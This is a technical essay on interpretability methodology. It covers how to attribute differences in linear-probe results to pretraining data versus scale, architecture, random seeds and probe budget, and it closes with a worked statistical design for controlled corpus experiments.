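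Distances also depend on the scale of the hidden states. Multiplying every vector by ten makes the critical noise ten times larger without changing what a probe can read. In OLMo-2 1B, the typical size of a coordinate grew about eightfold from the early to the late layers, so late layers appeared 7 to 15 times as robust as early ones for much of training. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same typical size, the ratio was about 2. Rescaling also removed most of the change over time. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 in raw units but went from 13.8 to 15.0 after rescaling. On this evidence, the robustness of the model's encoding of moral words changed little while probe accuracy was flat.

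Reblitz-Richardson got a more promising result by fine-tuning three models from the same early checkpoint. One was trained on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated declarations such as "Stealing is wrong", and one, as a control, on writing by Darwin. Peak probe accuracy was similar, at 0.740, 0.750 and 0.750 respectively, but the critical noise was 7.38 for the stories, 5.63 for the declarations and 6.94 for Darwin. This suggested that the declarations had produced a more fragile representation.

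These values came from only five noise levels and were capped at the highest. They also weren't adjusted for scale, although the hidden states of the model trained on declarations were about 10% smaller than those of the other two. In a later addition to the paper, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the experiment and calculated the critical noise exactly from the distances to the boundary. The model trained on declarations was still the most fragile. Its critical noise was 2.90 in raw units, compared with 4.11 and 4.63 for the other two, and 1.37 after rescaling, compared with 1.75 and 1.87. The rescaled difference between stories and declarations was 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91.

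Reblitz-Richardson concludes that rescaling removes about two thirds of the raw difference of 1.34. But most of that reduction is a change of units, since rescaling divides all three values by more than two. In relative terms, the model trained on declarations tolerated 29% to 37% less noise than the others before rescaling and 22% to 27% less after. The effect is therefore less sensitive to scale than the paper suggests, but the interval still almost reaches zero, and the experiment has not yet been repeated with several random seeds.

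Anyone comparing the fragility of models should rescale the hidden states first, even when comparing the same layer. The clean accuracies should also be similar. A probe that starts at 65% needs far less noise to fall below 60% than one that starts at 95%, so unequal accuracies alone would produce a difference in critical noise.

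## When a difference between models can be attributed to pretraining data

If one model still encodes a property better than another after a researcher has matched the probing protocols and compared gaps as well as raw scores, the training data may not be the reason. Two released models usually differ in training text, architecture, tokenizer, training task, optimiser, number of tokens, random seed and any later fine-tuning, and the difference in probe scores reflects all of these together.

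To attribute the difference to data, a researcher needs a comparison in which the data vary and little else does. The table ranks five designs by how well they support such a claim, from strongest to weakest:

| Design | What it can show about data | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Same recipe, different corpora, several seeds for each | The choice of corpus caused the difference, for this recipe | The corpora may differ in more than the ingredient of interest |
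| Items of different frequency within one model | Items that are more common in the data are easier to read | Common items may be easier for other reasons |
| Checkpoints of one training run | How much text the model had processed when the property became readable | Exposure to the data and training time grow together |
| Same data, different architectures | Data did not cause the difference | Architecture or chance |
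| Unrelated released models | Nothing specific to data | Any part of the recipe |

*Architecture, Not Scale* illustrates the problem with comparing unrelated models. It compares circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a given task, in two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The circuits are more concentrated in models with grouped-query attention, in which attention heads share some of their computation, and the paper attributes the difference to this design. But the two families also have different training corpora, so the same comparison could support a claim about data. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute their results to training objectives, and that claim needs similar caution.

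### Controlling for the model's own confidence

Comparing architectures trained on the same data cannot show an effect of data, but it shows how far probe scores can differ without one. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, a single-author preprint, made this comparison for an unusual property: whether a model predicts the next token worse than its own confidence suggests. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The procedure has five steps:

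1. For every token, record the loss, the model's confidence (the highest probability it gave to any token) and the norm of the hidden state.
2. On the training text, fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from the confidence and the norm.
3. Label a token 1 if its loss is higher than the regression predicts, and 0 otherwise.
4. Train a linear probe to predict this label from the hidden state at one layer.
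5. On held-out text, correlate the probe's output with the loss after removing what the confidence and the norm explain of each.

The last step is a partial correlation, which Carmichael computes on ranks instead of raw values. For a probe output s, a loss ℓ and a single control variable c, it is

r(s, ℓ | c) = (r(s, ℓ) − r(s, c) · r(ℓ, c)) / √((1 − r(s, c)²)(1 − r(ℓ, c)²))

Suppose the probe's output correlates at 0.5 with the loss and −0.6 with the model's confidence, and the loss correlates at −0.7 with the confidence. The partial correlation between the probe's output and the loss, controlling for confidence, is (0.5 − 0.42) / 0.57 = 0.14. Most of the probe's apparent success came from the model's confidence, which anyone can read from the model's output without a probe.

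In GPT-2 (124 million parameters), the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after these controls. Across 14 models from six families, the controls removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average, with a range of 43.8% to 75.8%. Because this share varies by model, the controls can change which model scores higher. Qwen 2.5 7B had a higher raw correlation than GPT-2 (0.650 against 0.514) but a lower one after the controls (0.240 against 0.289).

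How much signal remains depends on the controls. When Carmichael also controlled for the entropy of the output distribution, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens, the scores fell further, to 0.211 for GPT-2 and 0.103 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Part of the signal that remained after the earlier controls was therefore also available from the output.

### Different architectures on the same corpus

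Pythia is a suite of models that share a corpus, a tokenizer, a type of optimiser and a form of learning-rate schedule. The corpus is the Pile, a collection of English documents with about 300 billion tokens. The developers also trained a second version of the suite on a deduplicated Pile, from which they had removed repeated text. Carmichael tested eight models from the original suite and one from the second version, and reports these partial correlations, each at the model's best layer:

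| Pythia model | Layers | Heads | Width | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 |
| 1.4B, deduplicated data | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.100 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 |

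The three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads score about 0.10, while the six other configurations score between 0.21 and 0.38. In those six, the score peaks in the middle or later layers, but in the 410M and 1.4B models it stays near 0.10 at every layer. Size doesn't explain the low scores, because the 1B model falls between these two and scores 0.246. More flexible probes did not close the gap, with the best multilayer probe reaching 0.139 on the 410M model and 0.172 on the 1.4B model.

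Since all the models were trained on nearly the same text, data cannot explain the difference between 0.10 and 0.38. Had the models been unrelated, a researcher might easily have attributed it to their corpora. The model trained on deduplicated text scored almost the same as the ordinary one, so repeated text did not cause the low scores. But removing duplicates is a mild change, so this result does not rule out an effect from training on a very different corpus.

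The evidence that the configuration causes the low scores is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, and the seven random seeds Carmichael used for each score varied only the probe. No other model in the suite has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the data cannot show which of the two matters. An exact permutation test gave p = 0.036, since only one of the 28 ways to pick two of the eight sizes produces such a large gap. The test assumes that the grouping was fixed in advance, so the evidence is weaker if the models were grouped this way because of the low scores.

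The score can also vary widely between checkpoints of the same run. The 1.4B model scored 0.314 after 1,000 training steps, 0.113 after 32,000, 0.214 after 64,000 and 0.106 at the end. Its score at step 64,000 was about as high as the 2.8B model's. The 1B model fell to 0.134 after 16,000 steps and recovered to 0.252 by step 32,000. Both models kept getting better at predicting text during these swings. The 1.4B model, which has 24 layers, could represent the signal early in training, but one run per model is not enough to tell whether this configuration always loses it.

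### A threshold in the probe's training data

A probe trained on too little data can score low, which can be mistaken for the model not encoding the property. Carmichael trained probes on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose hidden states have 896 dimensions, and varied the number of training tokens per dimension. The partial correlation stayed between 0.145 and 0.153 from 150 to 450 tokens per dimension, then reached 0.215 at 600 and 0.248 at 1,000. It began to rise somewhere between about 400,000 and 540,000 training tokens.

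Below the threshold, probes with different seeds gave almost the same score, with a standard deviation of 0.005 at 150 tokens per dimension, so a narrow interval across probe seeds does not show that the probe had enough data. Giving every model the same number of examples per dimension is not enough either, because the threshold may differ between models. Carmichael's standard budget of 350 tokens per dimension would have been too low for Qwen 2.5 0.5B but was enough for GPT-2 to score 0.288.

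At the standard budget, the probe on Pythia 410M would have trained on about 358,000 tokens, fewer than the probe on Qwen 2.5 0.5B needed. But Carmichael states that the low-scoring models stay low at budgets well above the threshold, and the smaller Pythia models scored well with even fewer tokens. A shortage of probe training data is therefore an unlikely explanation. A learning curve for each model would settle the question.

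### Why Mistral and Llama do not isolate data

Mistral 7B v0.3 and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 attention heads and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, but the partial correlation is 0.313 for Mistral and 0.093 for Llama. Since the architectures look alike, the difference might come from the training data.

The models match only in their high-level shape. Different companies trained them with different tokenizers, and neither has released its training corpus. The number of training tokens, the learning-rate schedule and the random seed may also matter. The tokenizer is a particular problem because the property is defined by the loss on each token. If one model predicts a word in one step and the other in two, their probes learn different labels. Carmichael therefore attributes the difference to the training recipe as a whole and treats the comparison as observational.

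The difference also depends on the text used to train the probe. The scores above come from Wikipedia articles. When Carmichael trained and tested probes on C4, a large collection of web pages, Mistral scored −0.010 and Llama −0.062, so neither probe found the signal. Among the eight models with published results for this test, only Phi-3 Mini still had a substantial score (0.223). Carmichael suggests that the noisier web text gives noisier labels. Whatever the reason, a claim about what two models learned in pretraining should hold for more than one probing corpus.

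### Frequency within one model

Comparing common and rare items within a single model avoids most of these problems. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* for factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. They tested whether a model represents a relation more linearly when its subjects and objects, such as "Miles Davis" and "trumpet", often appear together in the training text.

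Their measure of linearity is not a probe in the usual sense, because nobody trains a classifier on labels. It approximates the model's own computation from the subject to the object by a single linear map:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the hidden state of the subject at a middle layer, and o is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object. Merullo and colleagues computed W by averaging the derivatives of o with respect to s over eight examples of the relation, and then rescaled it. They tested the map by using it to edit hidden states. For instance, they edited the hidden state of "Miles Davis" so that the model should answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The map's causality is the share of such edits that succeed.

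They applied this to 24 relations in three models. For two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they had the exact training batches and counted how often each subject and object occurred in the same training sequence, across about 2 trillion tokens. For GPT-J, they used counts from whole documents in the Pile.

In the OLMo models, causality correlated more strongly with the logarithm of how often subjects and objects occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations with co-occurrence counts above 1,097 in GPT-J, 1,998 in the larger OLMo model and 4,447 in the smaller one. Merullo and colleagues suspect that larger models need fewer examples, but they do not draw a firm conclusion from three models.

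Comparing relations within one model gives better evidence about data than comparing two models, because the relations all share one architecture, tokenizer, optimiser and seed. None of these can explain why the model represents one relation more linearly than another. The OLMo checkpoints also help separate frequency from training time. After only 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the training text, relations that had already passed the frequency threshold usually had high causality.

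The evidence is still correlational because nobody assigned the frequencies at random. The relation between a country and its largest city is more common than the one between a star and its constellation, but it may also be easier for other reasons, such as more familiar names or more consistent phrasing. A model can also know facts without a good linear map. The larger OLMo model named the right constellation 84% of the time when its prompt included examples, although causality was only 44% and each star appeared with its constellation about 21 times on average. A randomised experiment would insert invented facts into the training text at different rates.

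Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate frequencies in the pretraining data from a model's representations. They trained a regression on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, which was trained on a different corpus. It estimated 65% of object frequencies to within a factor of ten, compared with 42% for a regression that used only the model's output probabilities and accuracy. The advantage was smaller from GPT-J to OLMo (49% against 41%). Some errors were large. For the star Arcturus, the regression predicted that its constellation occurred about 975,000 times, when the true count was 2,817. The link between frequency and linearity therefore carries over to another model, but it is too imprecise to reliably infer what an unknown corpus contains.

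Two models whose corpora are both public would allow a stronger test. For each item i, let n_A(i) and n_B(i) be its frequencies in the two corpora, and fit

score_A(i) − score_B(i) = a + b · log(n_A(i) / n_B(i))

The term a absorbs anything that raises all of one model's scores equally, and any general difference in architecture or tokenizer. If b is clearly positive, each model does relatively better on the items its own corpus contains more often. Items that are easy for both models no longer distort the result, because their difficulty largely cancels in the subtraction.

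### Changing only the corpus

The most direct test is to train the same kind of model on different data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with toxic text in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of OLMo-1B on C4, a dataset with most toxic content filtered out, and added text from the internet forum 4chan in proportions from 0% to 25%. They trained on each mixture twice, with different seeds.

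For every attention head, they trained a linear probe to predict from the head's output whether people had judged a text toxic. Average validation accuracy was higher with 25% forum text in the pretraining data than with none. They report p = 0.0002 and a 95% interval of 0.67 to 1.18 for the difference, apparently in percentage points. More heads also reached particularly high accuracy, which matters because they use the most informative heads to steer the model away from toxic output.

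A small artificial experiment suggests why this could happen. Li and colleagues trained transformers with only four dimensions on twelve kinds of sequence, so the directions for different kinds had to overlap. They made one group of sequences rarer and repeated each training run with ten seeds. As the rare group's share of the data grew, its directions overlapped less with the others. A concept with more training data may likewise get a more distinct direction in a language model, which would make it easier for a linear probe to read.

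The OLMo experiment supports a claim about data far better than a comparison of released models does, but it has two weaknesses. First, the researchers kept the amount of C4 constant as they added forum text, so the model with the most toxic text also trained on 28% more data (25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion). Second, 4chan posts differ from C4 in style and subject as well as toxicity. Adding the same amount of non-toxic forum text to a third group of models would address both problems.

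The third weakness is statistical. The test appears to compare the accuracies of the heads in two models. OLMo-1B has 384 heads, according to the paper, but all the heads in a model come from the same training run, so a narrow interval across heads does not show that the difference would recur in newly trained models.

### Variation between random seeds

Measuring how much models vary by chance requires training the same model several times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each run uses a different seed, which changes both the initial weights and the way the training documents are shuffled and combined into batches.

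Small Pythia models trained with different seeds were probed for seven properties, including part of speech, grammatical relations, coreference and sentiment, using a weighted mixture of all layers. Representations were similar across seeds, and so were the curves of probe scores during training, which rose from about step 1,000 and became stable for most tasks around step 10,000. For these properties, one run of a small Pythia model is usually a fair guide to runs with other seeds.

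Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were exceptions. Their training loss spiked suddenly, and their final task accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for that size. These were the only such outliers among the 50 runs. If two in ten were the usual rate for a given recipe, a comparison of two corpora with one run each would include at least one outlier 36% of the time.

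Two runs with the same accuracy may still succeed on different questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared how models with different seeds answered individual multiple-choice questions, and agreement settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A researcher who compares two models item by item therefore needs several runs of each, even if the overall scores are stable.

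The ten runs at 410 million parameters could also test Carmichael's conclusion, since that size has 24 layers and 16 heads. If all ten runs had partial correlations near 0.10, the original run's result could no longer plausibly be attributed to chance.

For bidirectional models, MultiBERTs serves the same purpose. In 2022, Sellam and colleagues released this set of 25 BERT-base models trained with different seeds. If another model differed from them only by its seed, it would have a 1 in 26 probability of getting a higher probe score than all 25. Such a score would therefore make chance an unlikely explanation, but it would not show which part of the recipe was responsible.

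### Patterns that different corpora share

Models trained on different text can also be surprisingly similar. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints of models trained on either the Pile or OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They compared the models' word probabilities with n-gram probabilities, which estimate how likely a word is given the previous n − 1 words by counting sequences in the training corpus.

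On both corpora, models first matched the overall frequency of words most closely, then the probabilities based on one preceding word, then on two, and so on. Word frequency, n-gram probability, and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities.

Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 models, using six seeds each for a transformer, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba and RWKV process text without a transformer's attention. For each seed, the three architectures received the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.93. Sharing the data thus made different architectures behave similarly, at least over the 4,000 steps of training.

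These results concern the models' output, not their hidden states. For hidden states, Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found the same sequence of three geometric phases during pretraining in OLMo and Pythia, which were trained on different corpora. Li and Subramani's finding that layer profiles were broadly similar in 25 models is consistent with this.

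Training data still affect what models learn, even when learning follows the same course. Michaelov and colleagues counted n-grams in each model's own training corpus, so models that followed the same pattern were fitting different statistics. Differences in data are therefore more likely to show up in particular words, facts or concepts than in the general shape of a layer profile. If two part-of-speech profiles do differ in shape, there are other explanations to consider before the corpus.

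### A minimal experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to show that adding legal documents to the training text makes legal concepts easier for a linear probe to read. A minimal experiment would look like this:

1. Build two corpora with the same number of tokens. In corpus A, 10% of the text is legal documents. In corpus B, other formal prose of similar length and difficulty takes their place.
2. Fix the architecture, tokenizer, optimiser, schedule and number of training steps.
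3. Train at least five models on each corpus, with the same five seeds for both.
4. Before looking at any results, choose the probe, the test items and the rule for selecting a layer on validation data.
5. Probe every model for the legal concepts and for a control property that legal text should not affect, such as the part of speech of common words.
6. Average the scores for each corpus and report the difference with a 95% interval calculated from the ten training runs.

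The number of runs matters because the run, not the test item or the attention head, is the unit that the corpus affects. If s is the standard deviation between runs on the same corpus, and there are n runs per corpus, the half-width of the interval is

t · √(2 / n) · s

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives:

| Runs per corpus | 95% interval for the difference |
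|---|---|
| 1 | cannot be calculated |
| 2 | ± 4.3 s |
| 3 | ± 2.3 s |
| 5 | ± 1.5 s |
| 10 | ± 0.9 s |

A permutation test, which does not assume normally distributed scores, requires a similar minimum number of runs. With three runs per corpus, there are 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups, so even if every model on corpus A beats every model on corpus B, the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. The lowest possible p-value is 0.029 with four runs and 0.008 with five, so with five runs a difference can be significant even if the groups overlap somewhat. Five runs per corpus give about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 s, and ten runs give the same chance of detecting one of 1.3 s.

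As an example, take these probe accuracies:

| Corpus | Accuracy in five runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A, with legal text | 84.1, 85.0, 83.6, 84.6, 84.7 | 84.4 |
| B, without | 82.9, 83.4, 82.2, 83.8, 82.7 | 83.0 |

The difference is 1.4 points, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 2.3. With only one run per corpus, the researcher might have observed a difference anywhere from −0.2 to 2.8 points, depending on which two runs they trained.

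Raw accuracy is a suitable measure here because the two groups of models differ only in their pretraining corpus. It is riskier to use for unrelated models. Subtracting an untrained model's score would not change the difference between the groups, since models with the same seed start from identical weights. The gain over layer 0 is still worth reporting, because the added text may have improved only the input embeddings. The control property shows whether the effect is specific to the property being studied. If accuracy on part of speech also rises by 1.4 points, corpus A probably produced better representations in general.

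A positive result would support the claim for models of this size trained with this recipe. To extend the claim, the researcher could vary the share of legal text, as Li and colleagues did with toxic text, or repeat the experiment with a second architecture. An effect that grows steadily with the share of legal text is harder to attribute to an accidental feature of one corpus.

Training ten models would take a moderate amount of compute by current standards. Li and colleagues trained each of their OLMo-1B models in under 12 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, so ten such runs would take fewer than 1,920 GPU-hours. Smaller models would need much less. A researcher can measure s for the property in question by probing the ten PolyPythias of one size.

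Researchers can run a rough pilot study on public models without new training. The 160-million-parameter PolyPythias were trained on the Pile with ten seeds, and Michaelov and colleagues trained transformers of the same architecture and size on OpenWebText with six seeds. After 1,000 steps, the PolyPythias had processed 2.1 billion tokens (1,000 × 1,024 × 2,048), the same number as the other models after 4,000 smaller steps (4,000 × 512 × 1,024). The two sets still differ in batch size and sequence length, and possibly in tokenizer and learning-rate schedule. Probe scores in the PolyPythias only begin to improve at about this point in training, so the pilot would suit simple properties that models learn early.
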